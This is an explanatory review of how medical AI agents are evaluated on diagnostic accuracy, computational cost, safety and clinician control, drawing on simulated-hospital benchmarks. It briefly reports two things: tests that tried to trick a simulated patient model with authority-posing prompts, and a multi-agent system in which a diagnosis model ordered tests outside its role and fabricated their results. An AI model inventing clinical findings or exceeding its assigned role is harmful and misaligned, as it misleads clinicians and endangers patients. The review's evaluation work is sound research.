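# Evaluating medical AI agents on accuracy, computational cost, clinical safety and human control

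## What a medical AI agent is and what it is judged on

A medical AI agent is a computer system, built on a language model, that works toward a clinical goal over several steps and uses tools such as a patient record or a test-ordering system. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much computation a task takes. An agent is judged on whether it gets the case right (accuracy), how much computation it takes to run (computational cost), whether it harms patients (clinical safety), and how far clinicians can still approve, change, stop or take over what it does (human control).

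### One patient, from history to admission

In an invented case, a 24-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night with pain that began around her navel and has moved to the lower right of her abdomen. A medical AI agent questions her by chat and reads her record. It orders blood tests, which show inflammation, and a pregnancy test, which is negative. It then requests an ultrasound scan, and the radiologist reports a swollen appendix. The agent enters appendicitis as the diagnosis, prescribes antibiotics and pain relief, asks for a surgeon and arranges a bed. This order of events is realistic. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) recorded much the same sequence when their agent MIRA worked through appendicitis cases in a simulated hospital record.

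An evaluator could measure something under every criterion at every step.

| Step | Accuracy | Computational cost | Safety | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Did the questions bring out that the pain had moved? | Tokens and minutes of conversation | Did the agent ask about allergies and a possible pregnancy? | Can a nurse break into the conversation? |
| Blood tests | How many of the tests that the case called for did it order? | Tokens spent reading the record and the results | Did it leave out the pregnancy test? | Does a clinician sign before the laboratory gets the order? |
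| Scan | Did it choose a suitable scan and use the report correctly? | Further model calls, and more tokens if it reads the images itself | Did it expose her to radiation without need? | Can the radiologist refuse or change the request? |
| Diagnosis | Does the answer match the reference diagnosis, the one that counts as correct? | Tokens spent on reasoning | Did it rule out the dangerous alternatives? | Can the surgeon see the evidence and overrule the answer? |
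| Prescription | Are drug and dose in line with the guideline? | Calls to a drug database | Did it check allergies and kidney function? | Does the agent send the prescription or only draft it? |
| Admission | Would a panel of physicians have admitted her? | Total tokens, money and elapsed time | Would it have sent a patient like her home? | Who can reverse the decision, and how fast? |

The rows depend on one another. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record at the start, every later step will be based on that mistake. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that a correct entry in the diagnosis row can hide problems in earlier rows. If the agent had ordered a CT scan, which uses radiation, before it knew whether the woman was pregnant, it would still have diagnosed appendicitis and scored full marks for the answer.

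This is a problem for benchmarks, the usual way of testing medical AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems under the same conditions. Most medical benchmarks present one input, take one response and check it against one reference answer. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) use an abdominal-pain workup as one example to argue that a right diagnosis reached through excessive or badly ordered tests is not clinically equivalent to one reached efficiently. They want benchmarks to score the whole path: whether each action made sense when the agent took it, whether any step was unsafe, and whether the agent wasted resources. Because good doctors take different paths, such a benchmark needs an expert panel to define a range of acceptable practice, which costs much more than an answer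 key.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from an alert

A language model that is given the full written case of the woman with abdominal pain and asked for the diagnosis answers once. Somebody else has already done much of the work by deciding what to ask her and which tests to run. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turned examination questions into simulated consultations. The models it tested, now superseded, performed much worse on the same problems when they had to collect the information themselves.

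An agent adds a loop to the language model, which Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes as a cycle of choosing an action, observing the result and revising the plan. In many systems, the model writes a structured request ("order a full blood count for this patient"), and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as new text for the model to read before the next step. Two hospitals can therefore run the same model and have quite different agents, because the software determines which records the model receives and which tools it can use. In an evaluation of clinical calculations that Ahn reviews, dedicated calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on earlier GPT models.

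A conventional decision-support tool has no such loop. It monitors the record for a condition its designers specified in advance, such as a penicillin prescription for a patient with a penicillin allergy, and shows the clinician a warning or a risk score. The clinician decides what to do next, and may do nothing. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) covers 54 randomised trials of medical AI, 14 of them on predictive and decision-support tools. Results leaned favourable in ten of the 14. In the others, the tool often interrupted clinicians with an alert that required a response, and in one trial clinicians accepted few of the alerts even though the system had found many more missing diagnoses than standard practice did. An agent that drafts orders for signature could have the same problem, since someone has to read the drafts.

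Researchers do not agree on which systems qualify as agents. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, accept a system with any one of several features, such as calling tools as needed or keeping a memory between steps. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, require all of planning, memory, tool use and a self-correcting loop, while Ardic (2026) considers memory useful but optional. The choice of definition greatly affects what counts as evidence. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, examined 28 reports and found that only 13 clearly described a system that takes several actions, changes course on new information, and uses a tool or hands over a case when needed. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance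 Framework* (2026) applies a strict test to 36 sources on agents and related systems, and 12 pass.

### Authority is a separate matter

The definition of an agent does not specify what it may do without asking. The agent in the emergency department could run through the entire sequence and give the surgeon a page of advice, or it could send the prescription to the pharmacy itself. The planning, tools and model might be identical in both cases. Baydili and colleagues make this distinction with order sets, the bundles of tests and treatments that doctors request together. They describe drafting an order set for a clinician to approve and placing it unasked as different levels of agency. A system can also act without approval and not be an agent in the sense used for language models. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose by a fixed formula, for example, does so many times a day.

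Hospitals can limit an agent's authority at different points because a clinical action has separable parts. Xu and colleagues split it into recommending, authorising and executing, and report that across the systems they surveyed, a human still approved high-risk or irreversible actions. An institution therefore grants autonomy for a particular task, and can grant it in degrees. Ardic likewise treats human oversight as a safeguard added in deployment, not as one of the agent's own capabilities. So a test of how well an agent diagnoses does not show how much authority it should have.

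### What each criterion covers

The basic measure of accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent's diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. That percentage combines missed conditions and false alarms, which clinicians prefer to measure separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis. An agent with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity detects 95 of them and misses five, but it also suspects appendicitis in 180 of the other 900. Njei and colleagues describe a similar problem in a microbiology agent, which had high sensitivity but flagged too many bacteria as possibly drug-resistant. This could lead to needless confirmation tests, delay and expense.

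Percentages from small samples also need a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. In a trial of an outpatient reception chatbot that El Arab and colleagues review, an automatic check flagged 34 of 40 responses that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, a sensitivity of 85%. A standard formula gives an interval of roughly 71% to 93%. With 400 such responses and the same sensitivity, the interval would narrow to 81% to 88%. Its width matters most for rare harms, because even a large study may contain only a few of them.

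Computational cost includes tokens, hardware, money and waiting time. It tends to be higher for agents than for models that answer once, because each pass through the loop calls the model again. Xu and colleagues note that delays also become longer and less predictable. The cost of care is separate and covers the tests, visits and admissions that result from the agent's decisions, so an agent that costs a few cents to run can still make care expensive by ordering many scans.

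Clinical safety concerns harm, which can come from something the agent failed to do as easily as from something it did. It needs to be measured separately from accuracy because every wrong answer lowers an accuracy score equally, whether the agent has confused two forms of stomach upset or missed an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Human control requires both formal authority and the practical ability to use it. A signature box at the end of the process provides formal authority, but El Arab and colleagues stress that it does not show that the person signing had the information, time and independence to catch a mistake.

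### Where the criteria pull against each other

The numbers in the next few examples are invented. One agent orders a scan only when the patient's history and blood tests suggest it is needed, and it names the right diagnosis in 85 of 100 patients. Another scans every patient and gets 90 right. The five extra correct diagnoses require perhaps 60 more scans, plus the computation to process the results. Whether they justify the extra scans and computation depends on what the five patients had.

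Accuracy and safety usually improve together, but a more accurate agent can be less safe. An agent that always favours the common explanation might be right in 92 of 100 cases but miss the only two ectopic pregnancies. A more cautious agent might be right in 88 cases and catch both. Most emergency physicians would presumably prefer the second agent, even though it would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

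Extra checking makes an agent safer but slower. If a second model spends two minutes reviewing each patient's prescriptions, a department that treats 90 patients a day adds three hours of waiting in total, and even a patient with a spreading infection waits longer for an antibiotic. Human approval takes up doctors' time, which is scarcer than computing time. If the agent takes 12 actions per patient and a doctor needs 30 seconds to consider each one, approval takes six minutes per patient, or six hours for 60 patients, which is most of a shift. Requiring approval only for the scan, the prescription and the admission reduces the total to 90 minutes, but the other nine actions per patient then go ahead before anyone has reviewed them.

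Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026) expected agents to take over routine activities while they themselves kept the monitoring, verification and responsibility. Because this work remains, measured time savings can mislead. El Arab and colleagues discuss a trial in which a system interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The consultation took 3.14 minutes, against 4.41 under usual care. But patients had spent 3.51 minutes with the system beforehand, specialists also had to read its reports, and the trial did not report the total time.

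More human control does not always improve accuracy or safety, either. If the agent is right in 90 of 100 cases and a tired reviewer changes ten of its diagnoses, correcting four and spoiling six, the team gets 88 right. Requiring a doctor's signature before the pharmacy releases any antibiotic stops some wrong drugs, but it also delays the right one when the only doctor on duty is treating a cardiac arrest.

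### What kind of evidence exists in 2026

Most published results on medical agents come from tests outside live care. Xu and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2025 and found 223 studies. Of these, 103 used benchmarks, 38 used simulated environments and 30 used records of past patients. Only six were pilot deployments under close supervision, and another six were prospective studies, which follow real patients in live care under a plan fixed beforehand. The setting of the other 40 is unclear. Among the 183 studies with a stated setting, about one in 15 involved live care.

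Njei and colleagues searched until December 2025 and, with their stricter definition, kept 43 studies. These too were mostly done in simulations or laboratories. They usually measured efficiency and diagnostic accuracy and rarely measured safety or effects on patients' health, so the evidence is very uneven across the four criteria. The most recent search, by El Arab and colleagues, runs to September 2026 and covers only nursing. Four of its 28 reports evaluated live or prospectively assessed work with patients, and two of those four clearly described an agent. Nurses or doctors still made the clinical decisions in all four.

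*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) summarises three further reviews that also found little clinical testing. The first found 20 studies of clinical agents and no prospective multicentre trial. The second found seven studies, one of which had used its system with real patients, and the third classed more than 60% of 32 studies as proofs of concept. The agreement among all these reviews is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, since they draw on much the same literature. Still, they used different definitions and search dates, and none found a large number of clinical trials. The shortage extends beyond agents. *Large language models in healthcare* (2026), which also proposes a five-part evaluation framework, counts 69 benchmark or simulation studies among 78 on medical language models of every kind.

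Medical AI agents can be sold before trials have tested them. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists 29 agents, many of them vendors' products for note-taking, scheduling or insurance approvals, and grades the evidence for each. Twenty have the lowest grade, meaning no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine have early observational or simulated results, and none has reached the grade that requires a prospective study of its effect on clinical work.

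## Measuring whether the agent gets the case right

Almost every published accuracy figure for a medical agent comes from a simulated encounter. A case file supplies the clinical findings, a language model plays the patient, the agent acts as the doctor, and a judge compares the agent's answer with the reference diagnosis. A fault in any of these four parts changes the score, sometimes raising it.

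### Building the encounter

Ferber and colleagues built the encounters for MIRA from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from about 300,000 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. For each case, they extracted the history, physical examination findings, scan reports and the earliest laboratory results from the first 24 hours. They blanked out every mention of the diagnosis in the reports and used the main discharge diagnosis as the reference diagnosis.

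A language model plays the patient and receives only the written history of the illness. It is instructed to answer from that text, to say that it does not know when the text has no answer, and to ignore anything a patient could not know on arrival, such as the result of a later scan. MIRA begins with one line that names the main symptom, and can then question the patient or call one of its 11 tools. When it orders a blood test, a simulated record server returns the value that the hospital measured at the time. Some other evaluations, such as the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, instead use a gatekeeper model that holds the case and releases a finding only on request.

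The encounter ends when MIRA admits the patient and enters a diagnosis, which the software forces it to do after 20 turns. Another language model then marks the answer, because simply comparing the words would reject "PE" when the reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In AgentClinic, the earlier simulation by Schmidgall and colleagues, the judging model is given the reference diagnosis and the agent's closing words and must reply yes or no.

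### Where each part can fail

A case's reference diagnosis may be wrong, or its file may lack the evidence needed to reach the right one. Two physicians reviewed 600 of MIRA's candidate cases and dropped 26 because essential information was missing, such as a chest X-ray that had reached the hospital only on paper. Another physician then checked 90 of the reference diagnoses against the full data and agreed with all of them, though this result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

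An earlier filter probably matters more. Ferber and colleagues kept only admissions in which the emergency department's initial diagnosis matched the final one. This was reasonable, because the first day's data may not be enough to identify an illness that became apparent later. But the filter presumably also removed patients whom the emergency doctors misdiagnosed at first, and a second opinion would help those patients most.

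The simulated patient may reveal the diagnosis too early. To check this, one physician read all 933 conversations in the study (311 cases, each handled once by MIRA and once by each of two groups of doctors). The physician found no premature disclosures, which puts the true rate below about 0.4%. In 31 conversations the patient mentioned tests from before the visit, as real patients do. The team also tried to trick the simulated patient into revealing the diagnosis, using 11 kinds of prompt, such as posing as a head of department, on each of 80 cases. None of the 880 attempts succeeded. The team then reworded 622 questions and asked them again. The two answers agreed for 99.4% of the questions, and about 99% of the answers matched the written history.

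These checks show that the patient model keeps to its text, but the text is a bigger weakness. A doctor wrote it for the discharge summary after the hospital had settled on a diagnosis, so an appendicitis patient's history is likely to include the migrating pain and omit irrelevant complaints. Ferber and colleagues concede that real patients speak less coherently, but reply that MIRA and the physicians faced the same simulated patient. Using the same patient supports the comparison between them but not the absolute score. A tidy typed history may also suit a language model better than it suits a doctor who is used to watching people.

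Clinicians' ratings also do not settle whether simulated patients are realistic. For *KlinikeBench*, a set of 333 simulated encounters written by clinicians, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 30 clinicians rate 50 unlabeled conversations. The simulated patients scored higher for realism than the patients in conversations adapted from real visits, but this may simply be because they were more orderly.

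Schmidgall and colleagues warn that the language model AgentClinic uses to report test results can also make findings up. Physicians who rated 20 of AgentClinic's conversations noticed a blood count with only two values and a clotting test that never came back. MIRA's server avoids inventing results by returning recorded ones, but it has none for tests the hospital never ran.

Finally, the automated judge may be too lenient or too strict. A board-certified physician re-marked 200 answers without knowing which came from MIRA, and agreed with the judge on 96.5% of them. Most of the roughly seven disagreements were about how specific an answer had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" counts as pneumonia. The judge showed no sign of favouring either MIRA or humans on the 37 patients for whom both gave an answer, but a sample this small could reveal only a large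 bias.

Fang and colleagues ran their own benchmark with four judges and four patient models on 50 tasks, and the ranking of eight agents stayed fairly stable. Every agent's score can shift even when the ranking stays the same, however. Schmidgall and colleagues did not test whether a different judge would change AgentClinic's results. With different patient models, GPT-4 as the doctor reached 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, and 46% when a weaker model, Mixtral, did. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* re-ran AgentClinic with GPT-4o-mini as patient, test reporter and judge, so its scores and the original ones come from different simulations, though both are called AgentClinic.

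### MIRA's score and the comparison with physicians

MIRA's answer matched the reference diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. The cases covered eight conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism and pancreatic cancer. MIRA identified appendicitis in 146 of 148 patients (98.6%) and pancreatitis in 92.3%. It did worse on urinary tract infections (77.6%) and worst on pneumonia (72.4%).

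Because accuracy varies this much between diseases, the average depends on the mix of patients. In a department that saw only appendicitis and pneumonia, in equal numbers, MIRA's average accuracy would be 85.5%. If 90% of those patients had pneumonia, it would be 75%. The low scores may also partly reflect problems with the labels. Both groups of physicians did comparatively badly on the same two infections, and Ferber and colleagues note that a single recorded diagnosis can misrepresent a patient when the record omits their circumstances.

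Physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same tools as MIRA. MIRA got 87.8% right, four board-certified physicians got 78.1%, and a mixed-seniority group of four residents and two specialists got 71.1%. The 95% intervals are roughly 84% to 91% for MIRA and 73% to 82% for the board-certified group. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap of almost ten points between those two, because the judge errs in only 3.5% of cases and shows no visible preference for either side. The researchers drew the subset to keep the proportion of cases that MIRA had already got right, so its 87.8% does not independently confirm its 88.9%.

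The study gives good evidence that, with a typed history and a menu of tests, MIRA named the recorded diagnosis more often than these ten doctors did. It is much weaker evidence about how MIRA compares with doctors at work, because the ten could not see whether the patient looked ill or press on the abdomen themselves. They also had to tick laboratory values one by one, because the team had left out the usual hospital panels, and they ordered fewer of the blood tests on file than MIRA did. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how patient the doctors were with the order form rather than how well they diagnose. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* quotes Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, as saying that such simulations are at "some remove" from everyday care.

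The small number of doctors is another limitation. Each case went to only one physician per group, so each board-certified physician handled about 78 cases. The statistical test accounts for chance in the selection of cases but not in the selection of the four physicians. Because physicians within a group shared no cases, there is also no way to tell how much they would have disagreed with each other.

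The comparison was also limited to patients who had one of the eight conditions and were ill enough for a hospital bed, so the scores by condition are sensitivities. MIRA's specificity remains unknown because nobody in the comparison had, for example, a harmless cramp that the agent could have mistaken for appendicitis. Emergency doctors spend much of their time ruling conditions out, and the comparison doesn't measure how well MIRA does this.

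MIRA also runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models have long since replaced. No one has published a test of whether a newer model in the same software would score higher. The Decoder describes such a test for AMIE, Google's consultation system. AMIE's specialised design gave a large advantage with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash but almost none with Gemini 2.5 Flash. MIRA's link to the hospital record would presumably remain useful with any model, but its separate planning step might not.

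### When the agent has to gather the facts

AgentClinic's core cases come from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The agent starts with a brief objective and has 20 turns to question the patient and order tests. Models' scores on the written questions only weakly predicted their accuracy in the simulation, and some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of their written score. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly diagnosed 62.1% of the simulated patients, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4 and 4.5% for Llama 2.

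Schmidgall and colleagues then checked a sample of GPT-4's conversations to see how many of the relevant facts it had obtained. On average it had collected 67% of them, with 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. Missing facts matter, but a nine-point difference seems too small to fully explain the wrong diagnoses. The turn limit had a larger effect. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% with 20 turns to 25% with ten, partly because it sometimes gave no diagnosis. With 30 turns it was also lower than with 20, at 43%, perhaps because the longer conversation was harder to process. The study's human baseline is of little use because it comes from only three physicians, who averaged 54% with a margin of 28.5 points either way.

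Current models do far better. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model trained for healthcare, gives results from a July 2026 run of AgentClinic with clearer commands for ordering tests and submitting a diagnosis. Cura 1T scored 79.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 79.4% and GPT-5.5 68.4%. These scores can't be compared directly with the older ones because the commands and the mix of cases changed. The model that Cura 1T started from failed mainly by diagnosing before finishing the workup.

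Conversation no longer always lowers accuracy. Fang and colleagues gave models either the patient's intake information all at once or a live encounter with the same patient. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher in the encounter, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's was 34.5 points lower. The gain may come from test results, which the agent could obtain only in the encounter. The loss is harder to explain. Failure to ask was not the main cause, since DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians had marked as essential, about as many as the best models, but still correctly diagnosed only 29.4% of the patients.

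On the same benchmark, an agent can diagnose a case correctly and still fail it. A strict pass requires the right diagnosis, every essential question, every required action, and correct details in the orders. Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed only 29.4%. Missed actions accounted for most of that gap, as it completed every required action in only 44.1% of cases. A typical case lists four essential topics and five required actions, and missing any one of the nine means failing the case. Another competent doctor might have skipped the same step, so these results don't mean that seven in ten patients received bad care.

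*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of online consultations, found a similar gap with a different rule. An agent must pass on its care plan, its communication with the patient and its use of tools in the same consultation. In November 2026 the best configuration did so in 23.4% of the public cases. Models that asked more questions tended to produce better care plans, but also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Those models also gave longer replies, which leave more room for error, so asking more questions may not be the cause.

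### Tasks judged by the action in the record

Much clinical work besides diagnosis ends with an entry in the patient's record, and *MedAgentBench* (2025) tests whether agents can do this work. Clinicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories for a simulated record system with 100 patients and more than 700,000 entries. Some tasks require the agent to look up information, and others require it to place an order. The system uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging data between hospital software, so an order is a structured message with a field for each detail. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the agent gets one attempt with at most eight rounds, and it succeeds if it makes the correct requests and produces the required information or order.

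This kind of marking doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but a single error can lose all the marks. In one task, Kimi-K2.6, the general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues trained further to make Cura 1T, had to refer a patient to an orthopaedic surgeon. It chose the right service but scored zero because it marked the referral "routine" instead of giving it the highest urgency.

Scores on MedAgentBench have risen quickly. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the top scorer in the original results, at 69.67%. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 94.0% for Cura 1T, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. A version of their model specialised for this benchmark reached 97.3%. The highest score, 98.0%, came from GPT-4.1 with an added memory, on a second version of the test.

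The differences between the top scores mean little. With 300 tasks, scores of 94.0% and 93.7% differ by one task, and the 95% interval around the higher score runs from about 91% to 96%. Chen and colleagues did not train on the benchmark tasks, but they used benchmark scores to decide which training rounds to keep, so the 97.3% is the best of several tries.

Chen and colleagues' setup also logs each order without carrying it out, and the grader checks the logged message, so an order that looks right but conflicts with an existing one could pass. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 longer tasks from real consultations between doctors, executes each order and inspects the record afterwards. Its tasks take 27 tool calls on average, whereas most MedAgentBench tasks need a single step. GPT-5.5 scored 89.4% on MedAgentBench but completed 46% of the PhysicianBench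 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 91.3% to 6%, a drop so large that trouble with the test's tools may partly explain it.

The table gives the best result by a released model on each of these tests, along with one on *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which covers nine kinds of healthcare task.

| Test | What counts as success | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Correct information or order, usually in one step | 94.0% (Cura 1T) | Chen and colleagues |
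| KlinikeBench, diagnosis only | Diagnosis matches the reference | 90.7% (Claude Opus 5 and 5.5) | Fang and colleagues |
| AgentClinic, revised commands | Diagnosis matches the reference | 79.6% (Cura 1T) | Chen and colleagues |
| HealthAgentBench | Output meets a hidden standard | 57.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | *HealthAgentBench* |
| PhysicianBench | Every stage of a long task is correct | 46% (GPT-5.5) | Liu and colleagues |
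| KlinikeBench, strict | Diagnosis, questions and actions are all correct | 29.4% (Claude Opus 5) | Fang and colleagues |
| TeleMedBench, public cases | Care plan, communication and tool use all pass | 23.4% | Zhu and colleagues |

The models, cases and dates differ from row to row, but the two KlinikeBench rows use the same model and the same patients. Changing only the definition of success lowers that model's score by 61 points.

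### Whether the best parts make the best system

Developers often divide the work among several models, and a hospital might reasonably pick the best model for each task. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested that strategy on 2,400 MIMIC patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis or diverticulitis. They split the work into gathering information, interpreting laboratory values and making the diagnosis. They used 20 cases to develop the prompts, 1,190 to find the best model for each task, and the remaining 1,190 to compare eight single-agent and 26 multi-agent systems.

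GPT-4o performed best at gathering information, GPT-4.1 at interpretation and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis. All three have since been superseded. Combined in one system, they diagnosed 67.7% of the patients correctly, a lower share than 23 of the other 25 multi-agent systems. The best multi-agent system reached 77.4%, and the best single model reached 75.6%.

The failures arose where one model handed over to the next. In 7% of cases GPT-4o stopped gathering information too early, often without the scan that a pancreatitis patient needed. Gemini, which was supposed only to diagnose, then tried to order tests itself and made up the results. The assembled system invented results in 165 cases (13.87%), compared with five (0.42%) for the top system. Among the 174 patients whom only the top system diagnosed correctly, invented results accounted for 81 of the failures and insufficient information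 for 63.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models were incompatible because each was suited to a different style of input. That is plausible, since systems made of three different models tended to do worse than the others, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the "best" gathering model may just have been the one that used tests most sparingly. They chose it by how many guideline-recommended categories it covered per test ordered, which favors models that order few tests. Across all the systems, this measure was essentially uncorrelated with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06).

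The gap of almost ten points is probably also somewhat inflated, because the top system was ranked first on the same cases used for the comparison. But chance is unlikely to explain losing to nearly every rival. Under either explanation, a hospital that buys a triage agent from one company and a diagnostic agent from another cannot infer the pair's accuracy from what each company advertises, so it has to test them together.

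### What an accuracy report should contain

An agent may solve a case on one run and fail it on the next, so a report needs repeated runs. Ferber and colleagues ran most of their analyses once, and Fang and colleagues ran each model once per task. HealthRex's PhysicianBench leaderboard is more informative. GPT-5.5 averaged 46.3% over three runs, solving 57.4% of the tasks at least once but only 28.0% all three times. Its result therefore varied between runs on almost three tasks out of ten. For a hospital that will run the agent once per patient, the average is the relevant accuracy, and the gap between the other two figures shows how far a single success can be trusted.

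Every percentage should come with its confidence interval and number of cases, especially when the report breaks results down by condition. MIRA's comparison with physicians included 26 pneumonia patients. If an agent diagnosed 19 of the 26 correctly, it would score 73% with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%, which is too wide to show whether the agent is good or poor at diagnosis.

Results by patient group need the same care. Ferber and colleagues altered the simulated patients in six ways and concluded that MIRA's performance was stable. But in the variation on the patient's sex, accuracy fell by ten points (interval 2.5 to 17.5). The drop was no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. However, with only 80 cases per variation, a nonsignificant result can't rule out a serious disparity and should be treated as inconclusive.

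The cases should be recent, and the model's developers should not have had access to them. Any researcher who completes a short course can use MIMIC-IV, and companies do not disclose their training data, so a model may have trained on the cases used to test it. Ferber and colleagues accept that MIRA's score may be an upper bound for this reason. Fang and colleagues released all their tasks and almost 14,000 recorded attempts, which helps other researchers but means that any later model may have trained on them. Zhu and colleagues keep 417 of their 996 cases private. A hospital can similarly test an agent on cases from its own patients in the months after the model's release, as long as it fixes the agent's version, the patient model and the judge beforehand and reports all three. Such details are often missing. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical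 Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that ten described their methods in too little detail for a full assessment.

Physicians should settle disputed labels without knowing which answer came from the agent, and at least two of them should judge each case independently. They also need to review some cases in which the agent matches the reference diagnosis, because reviewing only the mismatches can raise its measured accuracy but never lower it. Suppose an agent matches the reference diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases, and the physicians side with it in five of the 20 mismatches. Its measured accuracy rises to 85%. If the agent and the original doctors made the same mistake in three of the 80 matches, the correct figure is 82%.

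## Counting the cost of computation and of care

Using an agent involves three separate costs: computation, care, and the time clinicians spend working with it. Evaluations often report only one of these as "the cost". A single total would not be much better, because different people pay for each and reducing one can increase another.

| Account | What it counts | Who usually pays | When it becomes a limit |
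|---|---|---|---|
| Computational cost | Tokens, hardware, waiting for the model | The hospital, directly or through a vendor's fee | The model runs on the hospital's own machines, the case is urgent, or volume is high |
| Cost of care | Tests, scans, visits, admissions | An insurer, a public health system or the patient | Scanners are scarce, or a small excess recurs in thousands of patients |
| Clinicians' time | Briefing the agent, reading and correcting its output | The employer in salaries, other patients in waiting | The shift is busy and somebody has to read every output |

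How a hospital is funded affects which agents it will buy. An agent that orders fewer scans saves money for a hospital with a fixed budget, but it reduces income for a hospital that bills insurers for each scan, which still has to pay for the computation.

### What the extra tokens buy

An agent uses many more tokens than a model that answers once, largely because it rereads earlier text. At each step, the software typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent has read a total of 15,000 by its fifth step and 55,000 by its tenth. Storing the processed text between steps reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

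*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* measured the increase for OpenManus, an open-source agent system that can browse the web, run code and edit files. Every version ran on Llama-4, so any difference from plain Llama-4 comes from the software around the model. Newer models have since replaced Llama-4. The table gives the results on 214 AgentClinic cases adapted from examination questions.

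| System | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| OpenManus, unmodified | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| OpenManus with physician-assistant instructions | 56.5% | 142,316 | 54.6 |
| The same, with encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 |

A useful way to compare two such systems is the cost of each additional correct diagnosis, which is the difference in cost divided by the difference in accuracy. The most elaborate agent used 154,381 more tokens per case than Llama-4 alone and got 8.9 more cases right in every hundred, which works out to about 1.7 million extra tokens per additional correct diagnosis. Those tokens would cost $1.70 at an assumed average price of $1 per million, or $17 at $10 per million. Either would be cheap for a correct diagnosis that a patient would otherwise not have received.

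The number of extra tokens matters less than whether the gain is real, and the gain was not statistically significant. Assuming the two results are independent, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from half a point in Llama-4's favour to 18 points in the agent's. Each additional correct diagnosis would take about 0.8 million tokens if the difference were 18 points, while at the other end of the range the extra tokens would bring no improvement. The unmodified version used six times as many tokens as Llama-4 alone and scored slightly lower, so using more tokens does not guarantee a gain.

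The pattern was similar on the 200 AgentClinic cases drawn from hospital records. The version with physician-assistant instructions got 28.0% right using 184,227 tokens. Encouraging it to use tools raised the total to 217,425 tokens and lowered accuracy to 27.5%, a difference of one patient. Compared with plain Llama-4, the physician-assistant instructions alone took either 2.4 million or 4.2 million extra tokens per additional correct diagnosis, depending on whether Llama-4's own accuracy was 21.0%, as a table in the paper reports, or 24.0%, as the text does. The gains quoted in the paper's discussion match the 21.0% figure.

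On MedAgentsBench, a set of 862 hard multiple-choice questions, the agent's advantage was clearer. Accuracy rose from 23.2% with Llama-4 alone to 30.3% with OpenManus, a statistically significant gain. Llama-4 alone used 276 tokens per question and OpenManus used 29,150, about a hundred times as many. Such multiples are a poor guide to value because they depend on the starting amount. Token use rose only twelvefold on AgentClinic, but the agent needed more extra tokens there for each additional correct answer than the roughly 410,000 it needed on MedAgentsBench.

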